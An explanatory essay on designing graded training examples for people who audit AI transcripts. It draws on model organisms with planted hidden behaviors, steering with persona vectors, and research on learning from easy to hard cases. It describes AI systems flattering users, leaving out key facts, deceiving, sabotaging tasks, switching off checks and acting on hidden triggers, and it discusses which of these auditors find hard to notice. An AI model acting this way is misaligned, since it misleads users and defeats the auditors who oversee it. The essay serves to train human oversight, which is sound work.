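Each sycophantic reply has an honest partner that matches it in length, topic and warmth, so trainees can't succeed by flagging long or gushing replies. The honest reply's warmth has to come from friendliness, because unearned praise for the menu would make that reply sycophantic too.

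The example works because auditors can check the answer with arithmetic. If the user had asked about a logo, raters could reasonably disagree about whether praise was sycophantic. The mildest reply is the hardest to catch because everything in it may be true. An auditor has to read the plan and do the arithmetic to see what the reply leaves out.

### Writing the replies, or asking a model for them

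A person writing examples by hand can control nearly everything in them. Editing one honest reply is safer than writing ten new ones, because the sentences the editor doesn't change stay identical across versions. But the results depend on the editor's idea of how models misbehave, which may be wrong. Long records of an agent's work are also much harder to edit than short replies, because if the editor turns a passed test into a failed one, everything the agent did afterwards has to be consistent with the failure.

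Asking a model for the examples is faster, but a designer who asks for "slightly" or "extremely" sycophantic replies shouldn't assume that five different words will produce five different strengths. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, and varied only the word for how much more, using ten words in all. With the model's randomness turned off, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced an allocation of 50% in every run, while "moderately" typically produced less, 45%. When the request stated that the current share was 75%, all ten words typically produced 80%. The study tested one model on dividing up working time, so sycophancy may behave differently.

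Choosing words to suit the trait helps control its strength. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) reports that one fixed series of phrases, from "extremely not" to "extremely", controlled strength significantly worse than phrases selected for each attribute and model. *SAC* (2025) describes a method that gives each of five levels its own adjectives, such as "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive" at the top of one scale. For the lunch van, a designer can do better still by telling the model what each reply must do, such as leave out the loss or agree that 40 meals is enough, so that anyone can check whether the model complied.

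Models can also be bad at playing villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, and used AI raters to score how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A designer who asks for quiet sabotage may therefore get open hostility instead.

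It is also unclear whether such a model is really deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model playing a deceitful character may just be following instructions, and that a prompt can sometimes change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. They see much the same problem in model organisms, since a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without intending to mislead her. This problem matters most to people building detectors of deceptive intent. A course for auditors can avoid much of it by using cases where the record contradicts the model's reply and teaching auditors to find the contradiction.

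### Models with planted faults

Model organisms misbehave without being told to, and researchers have published many of them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. The behaviors include flattery, deferring to users, inventing citations and secretly favoring a particular country. They made all 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, and also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behavior and others on invented documents that described it.

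A designer can put any question to these models and collect as many replies as the course needs. The unmodified Llama model can answer the same questions to show normal behavior. For one of the behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. A designer could submit the lunch-van plan twice, mentioning a job at Anthropic in only one version, and might get a sycophantic reply and an honest one from the same model.

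The designer knows each model's hidden behavior, but not whether a given transcript shows it. A model that usually defers to users will sometimes correct one, so someone still has to label every reply. The designer also can't choose the strength of an example in advance, so they have to collect many replies and sort them afterwards. Results from an automated auditor give a rough idea of where to look for subtle cases. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned each model and guessed its hidden behavior. Using ordinary conversation, it identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users in only 17 of 64.

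A model may also get the lunch van wrong because it is bad at arithmetic. A designer could check this with the method Jiang and colleagues used to label reversals. They asked each model a neutral question 30 times and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then they asked again with the user preferring the opposite answer. The designer could ask the model 30 times about a stranger's lunch van. If it nearly always finds the loss there but not in the user's plan, bad arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

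*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version of the model organism that Marks and colleagues built in 2025, whose objective was to please reward models. The new version is based on Llama 3.3 70B and was released with its training data. To make some of that data, the researchers sampled several replies to each question, using different instructions and opening words to bring out more or less of the behavior. They scored each reply by how many of the relevant quirks it showed, then paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest. These pairs are almost ready-made strong and weak examples of the same case, with strength measured by the number of quirks.

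Unfortunately, the quirks are very odd. The model writes that July has 31.0 days, and recommends documentaries after explaining photosynthesis. Trainees could do well on these examples by looking for needless decimals, but that would not help them notice when a chatbot praises a bad plan.

If a planted fault is too faint, a designer can exaggerate the model itself. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate word a score, called a logit. Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, a method from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the scores before and after a round of training:

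amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

If training raised the score for "brilliant" from 2 to 3, then α = 1 raises it to 4. This is the caricature formula, with the earlier model in place of the average face. It has the same drawback of enlarging everything that training changed, including any needless decimals.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering means adding something to a model's internal activity while it writes. At each of its layers, the network represents the text as long lists of numbers. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe how to find the right numbers to add with persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2025:

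1. Write five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair calls for the trait, here sycophancy, and the other discourages it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each of the ten instructions, which gives 200 replies.
3. Record the activity at one layer and average it over each reply. Then average the 100 sycophantic replies together, and do the same for the 100 neutral ones.
4. Subtract the neutral average from the sycophantic average. The result is the persona vector.

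To steer the model, multiply the vector by a chosen number α and add it to the activity at every step of the reply:

steered activity = activity + α × persona vector

Real models use thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the sycophantic average is (5, 2, 1) and the neutral average is (3, 2, 2), the persona vector is the difference, (2, 0, −1). With α = 1.5, adding 1.5 times this vector to activity of (4, 1, 3) gives (7, 1, 1.5). The second number stays the same because the two averages have the same second number.

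Raising the multiplier strengthens the trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a small Llama model toward 50 behaviors with multipliers from 1 to 20, and had an AI judge score the replies. Trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate multiplier and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the multiplier increased, approaching zero at high settings. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for replies to plain instructions. That average probably includes many badly chosen multipliers, so a careful designer should do better. For misaligned behaviors, steering produced only slightly higher trait scores on average than instructing the same model (71.3 versus 69.4), although sycophancy was among the traits that gained most.

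Ordinary tests can miss the loss of fluency, so someone has to read the replies. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, barely changed for most traits, even at settings where the writing had become incoherent. They also tried steering only three attention heads, which are small components of the network. This gave the best balance between trait strength and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons, but three of the four exceptions came from strengthening harmful traits in Llama, including sycophancy.

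A multiplier does not correspond to a fixed strength of behavior, so a designer has to measure what each setting does. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Dosing* for a controller, a small trained network that adjusts the model's activity in place of a fixed vector. They scored replies to ten questions at a range of settings, fitted a curve, and used it to choose the setting for each strength they wanted. On ten new questions, target sycophancy strengths of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 in the model Qwen3-8B, with coherence around 90. The setting for a strength of 40 was 1.11 in that model but 0.38 in a Llama model and 0.30 in a Gemma model. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, the setting for a strength of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

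These figures are averages over many replies, and a single reply can miss its target. In one example, the Llama model produced a reply that scored 83.4 when asked for 40. A designer should therefore generate a batch at each setting and choose replies by their measured strength.

Steering toward sycophancy also changes the tone. Jin and colleagues show four answers to a user who thinks that modern architecture lacks charm. The weakest calls the question nuanced, the next praises it, the third agrees with the user, and the strongest opens with "Oh, absolutely!" Steering would suit the stronger replies in the lunch-van series, but it seems a poor way to produce the mildest one, which is calm and useful but leaves out one fact. A person should probably write that reply.

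### Checking the finished set

The designer's intended strengths are only guesses until other people have rated the replies. Raters should see the lunch-van replies in random order, without knowing the intended strengths or how the replies were made. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes a scale that could be adapted for this. A score of 0 means putting truth first, 50 is neutral, and 100 is unconditional agreement and effusive flattery. Coherence is scored separately. Scores from different scales are not interchangeable. For example, the even-handed answer about architecture scored 0 on the scale Jin and colleagues used.

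Two raters may use the numbers differently and still agree on the order. Five replies make ten pairs, and the raters agree on a pair if both put the same reply higher. If one ranks the replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, they agree on nine pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement, is then (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. If raters keep disagreeing about the order of the same two replies, the series effectively has four strengths instead of five.

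AI judges can do some of the rating, and Izawa and colleagues report that their judge's scores were consistent with human ratings. But Bas and Novak warn that a judge may score exaggerated, caricature-like replies higher than subtle, realistic ones. That would be a serious problem in a set that needs both, so people should rate at least the subtle examples.

The next step is to check the examples for giveaways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that automatic lie detectors often pick up features that just happen to accompany lies, and trainees could do the same. A simple test is whether a crude program can separate the bad replies from the honest ones. A program that uses only length should have an AUROC near 0.5. Jiang and colleagues tried programs that used only words and short sequences of letters, and the better one averaged 0.61 despite the ban on opening remarks about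 the user's preference. They tested the programs on topics that weren't used in training, so that memorizing topics wouldn't help.

For the lunch van, the program would quickly learn that honest replies contain words like "lose". That is the real cue, so the designer should remove the sentences about money before running the test. If the program still succeeds, it is using some other cue.

As with rewritten transcripts, the honest replies need the same treatment as the bad ones, so one person should edit both, or one model should write both from similar instructions. If only the sycophantic replies were steered, trainees would learn to recognize the slightly damaged prose of a steered model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes a control that adds a random direction of the same size as the sycophantic one. Honest replies made that way might show similar damage without the sycophancy, though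 a designer would have to check that they were still honest.

The replies should also come from several models. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on one family of models, the average AUROC was 0.667 on the same family and 0.595 on other families. Detectors trained on two families of freely available models and tested on a third scored 0.85 or above, but they had more training data and a different test, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Models in the same family also seemed to share patterns, which suggests that three sizes of Qwen are a poor substitute for three families. Human auditors may generalize better than these detectors, but someone who has seen only one chatbot flatter could easily mistake that chatbot's style for flattery.

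One of these results casts some doubt on the use of exaggerated examples. Detectors trained on GPT or Gemini models reached about 0.65 on Qwen, while those trained on Gemma or Mistral models reached only 0.54 and 0.56 on GPT. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned more from the commercial models' subtler sycophancy. Sycophancy in the GPT models was also somewhat harder to detect overall, which could explain part of the difference.

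### Which misbehaviors have degrees

Flattery comes in degrees, which is consistent with the steering results from Jin and colleagues. They requested four strengths of each trait from three models, and their method could attempt 11 of the 12 requests for sycophancy, compared with seven of 12 for making things up.

A single false statement is harder to make at several strengths. "All 50 tests passed" is false if two failed, and there is no half-false version of it. Jin and colleagues asked about an invented computer chip at requested strengths of 40, 60 and 80. The answers at 40 and 60 acknowledged that the chip might be fictional and scored 8.6 and 28.7, while the answer at 80 described it as real and scored 91.4. An average score of 50 could therefore come from a mixture of outright inventions and honest answers, with few replies in between. To make graded examples of a lie, a designer can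 keep the lie fixed and vary how easy it is to find the evidence against it.

Deception by omission is easier to grade, because a model can leave out one important fact or six.

Sabotage varies on at least three scales: how many tasks a model sabotages, how openly it does so, and how much damage it causes. Treutlein and colleagues tested models that sabotaged tasks openly, but that doesn't tell us how often they did it or how much damage they caused. A single number can easily mix these scales. AuditBench measures the strength of a behavior as the share of 50 scenarios in which a judge scores the reply at least 5 out of 10. A model that scores 0 in 40 scenarios gets 20% whether it scores 5 or 10 in each of the other ten. A model that scores 4 every time gets 0%, although it misbehaves a little in every scenario.

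Examples for training auditors should exaggerate how openly the AI misbehaves, rather than how often or how much damage it does. More damaging misbehavior may be just as hard to notice. More frequent misbehavior makes a transcript easier to flag without making any single act easier to notice. If an auditor has a 20% chance of noticing each act of sabotage, independently of the others, then putting five acts in one transcript more than triples the chance of noticing at least one, to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

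## Ordering the examples from obvious to subtle

Once the lunch-van replies exist at five strengths, someone has to decide when trainees see each one. Suppose a course has time for 50 sycophantic replies and 50 honest partners. The designer could choose among four schedules:

- Exaggerated cases only: all 50 sycophantic replies are at strength 5, so trainees meet their first subtle case at work.
- Fading: trainees see ten replies at strength 5, then ten at each lower strength, ending with strength 1.
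- Subtle cases only: all 50 are at strength 1.
- Random order: trainees see the same replies as in fading, but shuffled.

Fading and random order use the same replies, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. The fading group sees ten subtle replies, while the group that practices only on subtle replies sees 50. If both groups end up equally good at subtle cases, the obvious ones must have taught the fading group something.

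Some experiments also reverse fading, moving from hard to easy. Others use idealized training, in which trainees see only clear members of each category. This resembles training on exaggerated cases, except that the clear cases are real.

### From Pavlov's dogs to *rock* and *lock*

Fading was first used to train animals. Pavlov used it to teach dogs to distinguish similar sights, sounds and touches, according to *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017). In 1952 the psychologist Douglas Lawrence taught rats to tell two similar brightnesses apart. Rats that started with 30 easy trials did better than rats that practiced on the hard pair throughout. He also found that a gradual change from easy to hard worked better than an abrupt one.

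People can benefit too. In an earlier experiment by Wisniewski and colleagues' research group, people learned to distinguish birdsongs that differed in speed. Those who went from easy pairs to hard ones did better than those who heard only hard pairs or heard pairs in random order. Those who went from hard to easy did worst, even though they also heard easy pairs.

The best-known attempt to use fading for something practical concerns English r and l. Many Japanese adults have trouble hearing the difference, even after years of exposure to English. The two sounds differ mainly in one band of frequencies, while Japanese listeners tend to be more sensitive to another band that doesn't separate them. McCandliss, Fiez and colleagues (2002), in *Success and failure in teaching the [r]–[l] contrast to Japanese adults*, recorded a man saying "rock" and "lock" and computed a range of sounds from the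 two recordings:

sound = lock + x × (rock − lock)

The listener hears the recorded "lock" at x = 0 and the recorded "rock" at x = 1. Values below 0 or above 1 exaggerate the difference, as in the formula for caricatures. The researchers made a second range from "load" and "road".

They divided 40 Japanese adults into five groups of eight. Two groups practiced throughout on a hard pair, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.7 for "lock" and "rock". Two groups started with an exaggerated pair, at −0.35 and 1.25, which became slightly more alike after eight correct answers in a row and slightly less alike after any mistake. Under each method, one group saw green check marks or red crosses after every answer, and the other got no feedback. Training took three sessions of about 20 minutes and 480 trials each. The fifth group had no training.

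| Training | Feedback | Gain on the practiced words, compared with no training | Gain on the other pair of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | No | Larger | Not reliable |
| Hard pair only | No | No reliable difference | Not reliable |
| Fading | Yes | Larger | Larger than with no training, when the two feedback groups are combined |
| Hard pair only | Yes | Larger | The same combined result |

Without feedback, fading worked but practice on the hard pair did not. With feedback, both worked, and their gains did not differ significantly. *Learning to discriminate English /r/ and /l/ in adulthood* (McClelland, 2014), by one of the researchers, says that people learned most quickly and robustly from the hard pair with feedback.

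Three of the eight listeners trained with fading but no feedback never got past the most exaggerated sounds in the first three sessions. One of these three could apparently hear the difference but had the labels reversed, which feedback on a few wrong answers would have corrected. All the groups that learned, with or without feedback, put the boundary between r and l in a different place from native speakers, so better discrimination doesn't guarantee a well-placed threshold.

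In *Teaching the /r/–/l/ discrimination to Japanese adults*, McClelland, Fiez and McCandliss (2002) tested listeners only on altered versions of one man's voice, and they acknowledge that these tests don't show whether the gain extends to new speakers. Training with many voices gives a better idea of the gain in ordinary speech. In one earlier project that used no exaggeration, 45 hours of practice on natural words from five speakers raised Japanese listeners' accuracy by an average of 19%, and the benefit lasted at least six months.

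Hazan, Iverson and Bannister (2005), in *The effect of acoustic enhancement and variability on phonetic category learning*, directly compared ways of training Japanese listeners to tell r from l, using ten sessions with words from ten speakers. One group heard natural recordings, another heard only recordings with the key frequencies pushed to extremes, and a third started with exaggerated recordings and moved to less exaggerated ones. A fourth heard increasing variation in features that don't distinguish r from l. All four methods raised accuracy by about 15 to 20 percentage points, so the exaggeration did no harm but seems to have added no benefit.

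Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) got a more encouraging result in *The Role of Temporal Acoustic Exaggeration in High Variability Phonetic Training*. They taught the vowels in "sheep" and "ship" to two groups of 20 Chinese speakers. The first group heard natural recordings for seven sessions. The second began with recordings stretched to three times their normal length, then heard them at 208%, 144% and finally normal length. On natural words from new speakers, the second group gained 9.7 percentage points and the first gained 5.2. The second group gained almost as much (9.2 points) on words it hadn't practiced. However, stretching a recording slows everything down, so the extra time to listen may have helped as much as the larger difference between the vowels.

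The r and l results are a serious argument against using fading to train auditors. A trainer who uses written or planted cases knows the answers and can always give feedback, and with feedback, training on the hard pair worked just as well as fading. But feedback may be less informative in an audit. A listener who is told they misheard "rock" knows which half-second of sound to reconsider, while an auditor who learns that a long transcript contained sabotage still doesn't know which lines should have given it away. That might be one reason the auditors studied by Shenoy and colleagues did not clearly improve when they learned the truth after each case. An exaggerated example could make the feedback more useful by making the relevant lines easier to find.

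### Why starting with obvious cases might work

One explanation is that obvious cases show people which feature matters. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of two tones, at 1,000 and 1,005 hertz. A listener who doesn't know how they differ might try loudness or length before pitch. With tones at 1,000 and 1,300 hertz, the difference in pitch is obvious, and the listener can then concentrate on pitch when the tones are closer.

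If this is the whole explanation, auditors need very few exaggerated examples. One or two would reveal the cue, and telling trainees about it might work just as well. The rest of the course could consist of subtle cases. Pashler and Mozer found support for this view in 2013, when they taught people to sort cartoon-like faces into categories. The faces varied in eye size, brightness, horn height and whether they had a nose, but only horn height determined the category. Fading helped when people had to find the relevant feature themselves, but not when the researchers told them which feature to use.

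Wisniewski and colleagues tested whether fading could do anything more. Twenty people sorted rapidly rising tones, some low-pitched and some high-pitched, into fast and slow. For half the participants, the low tones started with a large difference in speed that shrank over the session, while the high tones were hard to sort from the start. The other half had the reverse. The researchers told everyone that speed was what mattered, and the question "Slow or Fast?" stayed on the screen.

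Participants did better in whichever range of tones, low or high, they had practiced with fading, by about half a standard deviation. Speed mattered equally in both ranges, so they should have become equally good at both if fading only directs attention to the right feature. A second experiment with 18 experienced listeners found an advantage again the next day, on a new task (deciding which of two sounds was faster) that included some sounds shorter than those in training.

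So fading must do more than point to the relevant feature, at least for sounds like these. The first result only just reached statistical significance, and Wisniewski and colleagues caution that a similar experiment with pictures might turn out differently. They also accept that knowing what to attend to helps a lot, but their results suggest that practice can help further.

A second explanation is that practice gradually changes how people perceive the cases, or how strongly they connect particular features with each answer. When two sounds are very different, they share few features, so learners quickly connect the distinctive ones with the right answers. Those connections help them when the sounds become more alike. When the sounds are nearly identical from the start, learners mostly notice features the sounds share, so they learn slowly.

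Even Spence's simple model of pigeons can produce this benefit. With the invented strengths used earlier, a bird trained with 550 nanometers rewarded and 560 not has a response of 20 to 550 and −20 to 560, a gap of 40. A bird trained on the easier contrast, with 540 rewarded and 560 not, has a response of 0 to 550 and 41 − 100 = −59 to 560, a gap of 59. The second bird responds less strongly to 550 but distinguishes 550 from 560 better.

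McCandliss and colleagues started from a version of this explanation in which the brain strengthens whatever response it already makes. If r and l sound the same to someone, hearing them again reinforces the habit of treating them as the same. An auditor who reads hundreds of subtly bad transcripts without noticing the problems or being told about them might likewise strengthen a habit of missing them. If this explanation is right, auditors would need many intermediate strengths, with steps small enough that they can still see the difference, and the benefit would be partly limited to the kind of material they practiced on. Practicing on flattering business advice that gradually becomes subtler might do little for an auditor who then has to review code, even if the cue has the same name in both.

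A third explanation concerns memory. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, build on a 2013 proposal by Giguère and Love that people often decide about a new case by recalling a few old ones. Suppose that 60% of the cases that look like the one in front of an auditor are bad. If looks are all the auditor has to go on, the best policy is to call every such case bad and be right 60% of the time. An auditor who instead recalls one similar case at random and copies its answer will say "bad" only 60% of the time. The chance of being right is then:

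0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

If the training had left out the misleading good cases, every similar case the auditor could recall would be bad, and accuracy would rise to 60%. On this explanation, the choice of cases matters more than their order, and a course of clear cases should not end with ambiguous ones, because they would reintroduce the misleading memories. That conflicts with the idea of gradual change, which requires trainees to progress step by step to the subtle cases.

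The conflict is smaller for cases that an auditor can check. An auditor who remembers the mildest lunch-van reply won't necessarily be misled by it, as long as they also remember to do the arithmetic.

### Easy, hard or both

In the mammogram study, Hornsby and Love trained one group to classify images as normal or tumorous using only images that other people had found relatively unambiguous. They trained another group on a representative range of images. The first group was more accurate on a test that included all kinds of images, although it struggled with those very unlike its training images.

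This is some of the best evidence for training on clear cases, because the task involves real images and an unfamiliar category. But Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) report in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* that the average benefit came from new images of easy and medium difficulty, and neither kind of training carried over to the hard ones. An auditor trained the same way might get better at judging easier cases but not the subtle ones that the training was for.

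Results on hard cases were more encouraging in a newer study, *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space*, a conference poster from May 2026. Rahman, Newton and Wammes taught two groups of people to categorize AI-generated pictures of rooms. One group's training included a much larger share of hard pictures, meaning those near the boundary between the categories. The group with easier training did better, especially on the pictures closest to the boundary, even though the other group had three times as much practice with those. It also did better on pictures from beyond the range it had practiced on, but not on new pictures from within that range. Both groups trained on some hard pictures, so this supports a mixture weighted toward easy cases more than it supports leaving out the hard ones.

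Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013), in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, found the opposite with simpler pictures. They asked 16 people to decide whether patterns of dots formed rays or rings. An angle of 0 degrees gave perfect rays and 90 degrees gave perfect rings. One group trained with angles of 10 and 80 degrees, which were easy to tell apart, and the other with a harder pair, 35 and 55 degrees. Both groups trained with feedback for three days and took tests at 35 and 55 degrees. Both improved, but the group that trained with the harder pair improved more.

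More easy practice did not close the gap. Eight other people trained on the easy patterns for six to eight sessions, but they stopped improving after about the fifth, still below the level of the people with hard training. Using the same angles in the hard training as in the test didn't seem to matter either. Five people who trained with even more similar patterns, at 40 and 50 degrees, improved in much the same way.

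This experiment didn't test fading, so it doesn't show whether a few easy patterns at the beginning would have helped. It is strong evidence against a course made up only of exaggerated cases, because the people given easy patterns were already nearly perfect in the first session and had almost no mistakes to learn from. Auditors who score 100% on flagrant misbehavior may have the same problem.

Roads and colleagues tested whether the order of training examples matters, using photographs of skin lesions. They trained 62 students to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions over 384 trials with feedback. Half the students saw 96 images ordered from easy to hard, and the other half saw the same images from hard to easy. Both groups improved on 48 images they hadn't seen in training, but neither order was reliably better.

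The title has some basis. In the middle third of the training, when both groups saw the same images of medium difficulty, the students who had started with easy images did much better. Two weeks later, they had also forgotten less about easy and medium images, though not about hard ones. The researchers chose the number of students to detect a large difference, so they could have missed a modest advantage. Still, there was no sign that starting with easy images helped students with the hardest ones.

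To put the lesions in order, Roads and colleagues needed to know how hard each one was. They had 112 untrained people judge which images looked alike, and used the answers to give each image a score:

ease = similarity to the other images in its category ÷ similarity to all the other images

A melanoma with a total similarity of 6 to other melanomas and 4 to harmless lesions would score 0.6. After training, students were more accurate on images with higher scores (the correlation was 0.66). An auditing course that uses real transcripts would need a similar score, because nobody set in advance how obvious the misbehavior in each transcript would be. However, untrained people would probably compare transcripts by topic and style, so experienced auditors would have to make the comparisons.

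### Simple rules and combinations of weak signs

The disagreement may come partly from differences in what people have to learn. *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration* (Spiering and Ashby, 2008) compared training in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy, and random order. When people could work out a rule and put it into words, all three orders worked equally well. When the answer depended on a combination of features that was hard to describe, people who started with the hardest items did much better than the others.

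Easy items may encourage people to settle for a rule that is too simple. Suppose two signs of sabotage are each scored from 0 to 10, and a transcript is bad if the scores add up to more than 10. Many honest transcripts have a fair amount of one sign or the other.

| Transcript | First sign | Second sign | Total | Truth | Result of "flag if the first sign is above 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 9 | 9 | 18 | Bad | Correct |
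| Obvious | 1 | 1 | 2 | Good | Correct |
| Subtle | 4 | 8 | 12 | Bad | Missed |
| Subtle | 7 | 2 | 9 | Good | False alarm |

Trainees who start with obvious transcripts can judge them all correctly by looking for only one sign, a habit that then fails on subtle transcripts. Starting with the subtle ones shows trainees immediately that one sign isn't enough.

This result doesn't apply to every task that involves several features. Diagnosing melanoma also requires people to combine color, shape and border, but starting with hard images gave no advantage. So it would be rash to train auditors from hard to easy based on one laboratory task. But the result is a good reason to ask, for each kind of misbehavior, whether an auditor can catch it with a rule.

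When there is a log of what the AI did, an auditor can often detect deception by comparing each claim in the reply with the log and flagging any contradiction. The hard part is finding the right line of the log, so a trainee who has understood this method from one or two obvious examples may gain little from several more that get gradually subtler. The time would be better spent on cases where the contradiction is hard to find. Without a log, an auditor may have to weigh vague wording, changes of story and convenient omissions, none of which proves much alone.

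Some kinds of sycophancy are easier to check for than others. With the lunch van, the auditor can check whether the reply tells the user about the loss. For the reversals Jiang and colleagues studied, the auditor can compare the reply with the model's answer to a neutral question. In feedback on a poem, tone is an unreliable cue, because a warm reply may be sincere and a cool one may still accept the user's view too readily, so a trainee who starts with gushing examples may learn to flag the wrong replies.

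A single rule is least useful for detecting sabotage, unless the model does something blatant, such as switching off the checks it is supposed to repair. In subtler cases, the auditor might ask whether the errors all push the result the same way, whether the model avoids mentioning them, and whether it makes similar errors when nothing is at stake. None of these signs is conclusive, because an honest but erratic model can show any of them.

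A designer may be able to avoid the trap without starting with the hardest cases, by exaggerating the combination of signs while leaving each sign ambiguous on its own. In the example with two signs, the obvious bad transcripts could score 9 and 5, or 5 and 9, while the obvious good ones score 5 and 1, or 1 and 5. The totals, 14 and 6, are still far apart. But a score of 5 on either sign can now belong to a good or a bad transcript, so no rule about one sign gets all four right. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

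### A sample schedule

The following schedule is an untested proposal for teaching auditors to spot sycophancy they can check, as in the lunch-van example. Each block has ten sycophantic replies and ten honest ones in random order, and trainees learn the right answer after each reply.

| Stage | Strength of the sycophantic replies | Blocks to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 and 3, mixed | 1 |
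| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, with replies from new models on new topics | 1 |

Half of the blocks are at the lowest strength because practice on easy cases alone seems to help only up to a point. The last stage is there because the benefit of fading may not extend far beyond the material people practice on.

To pass a block, a trainee must flag at least eight of the ten sycophantic replies and no more than two of the ten honest ones. The limit on honest replies prevents anyone from passing by flagging everything. A trainee who guesses would pass about once in 330 attempts. One who on average flags 90% of sycophantic replies and 10% of honest ones would pass 86% of the time, and one who flags 70% and 30% would pass 15% of the time.

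The speech studies used stricter rules that would suit auditors less well. Cheng and colleagues required more than 90% on a ten-word quiz, which means all ten. Someone who is right 90% of the time would manage that in only 35% of attempts, although trainees could choose to move on after repeating a session. McCandliss and colleagues made the next pair harder after eight correct answers in a row and easier after a single mistake. Listeners would stay near the difficulty at which they had an even chance of getting eight in a row, which corresponds to 92% accuracy on each trial. Moving to an easier pair after one mistake is reasonable when a trial takes seconds, but in an audit, one careless answer could lead to an hour of easier cases.

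A trainee who fails three blocks in any of the first three stages should move on anyway. Otherwise someone could spend the whole course on exaggerated replies, as three of the Japanese listeners spent their first three sessions on exaggerated sounds. In later stages, a trainee who catches five or fewer of the sycophantic replies should go back one stage for a single block.

Each block in the first three stages should include two extra replies, one sycophantic at strength 1 and one honest, which don't count toward passing. McCandliss and colleagues similarly used regular trials with the hard pair to track progress while the training sounds were still exaggerated. A trainee who keeps getting the extra replies right can go straight to stage 4. If trainees keep passing stages but do no better than chance on the extra replies, they are probably learning something that applies only to exaggerated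 cases, and the designer should change the examples.

The schedule would need changes for other kinds of misbehavior. For deception with a log, it could probably skip stages 2 and 3. For sabotage, it seems safer to mix obvious and subtle examples starting in the first block, so that trainees don't come to rely on one sign. Reviewing the minimum of 120 replies would take four hours at two minutes each, plus a few minutes for the extras. But reviewing 120 transcripts of an agent's work would take 30 hours at 15 minutes each, so most of the early stages would have to use excerpts.

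## Telling trainees what to look for

In the sample schedule, trainees learn the right answer after every reply, but the trainer still has to decide what else to tell them. For example, the mildest lunch-van reply gives friendly advice but never mentions that the user would lose $3,600 a month. The trainer could say only that the reply was sycophantic, or could also name the cue by pointing out the missing loss. Alternatively, the trainer could direct attention to an overall impression by asking how readily the chatbot went along with the plan.

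Nobody seems to have compared these options for people who read transcripts. The closest tests come from research on AI-generated faces, in which people decide whether a portrait shows a real person. Some of these studies used training faces with obvious flaws, and one enlarged the flawed part of each picture, but none exaggerated the faces as a caricature does.

A portrait contains all the evidence a viewer will get, and people form an impression of it within seconds. An auditor may have to read for an hour, and the decisive fact may be in a log or in the user's message instead of the reply. The cues also differ, because an extra tooth is only evidence that a face is AI-generated, while leaving out the loss is itself the fault in the sycophantic reply.

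### Pointing out flaws

An early attempt to teach people the flaws in AI faces achieved little. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (*Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, 2022) had 280 people judge whether each of 20 portraits was real or fake. The fakes came from StyleGAN2, a program that generates pictures of people who don't exist. One group first read a list of ten telltale signs, such as mismatched earrings and impossible backgrounds, with two example pictures for each. Another group read the list and kept a reminder on the screen throughout. Both groups were right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for a control group that did an unrelated task, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People with the reminder caught more fakes than the control group (69% versus 52%), but they also called more real faces fake (40% versus 32%).

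Some of the ten signs were much more reliable than others. When people cited mismatched earrings as their reason for calling a face fake, they were right about eight times for every mistake. When they cited accessories that made no sense, they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A long list of cues for auditors could easily mix good and bad ones in the same way. Asking trainees which cue led to each flag would show which ones to drop.

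In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) had more success with about five minutes of training. They showed people six faces from the newer StyleGAN3, each with an obvious flaw, such as a "middle tooth", and a comment pointing it out. Trainees then judged ten faces, learning after each whether they were right, and looked at the six flawed faces again. Some participants were super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces.

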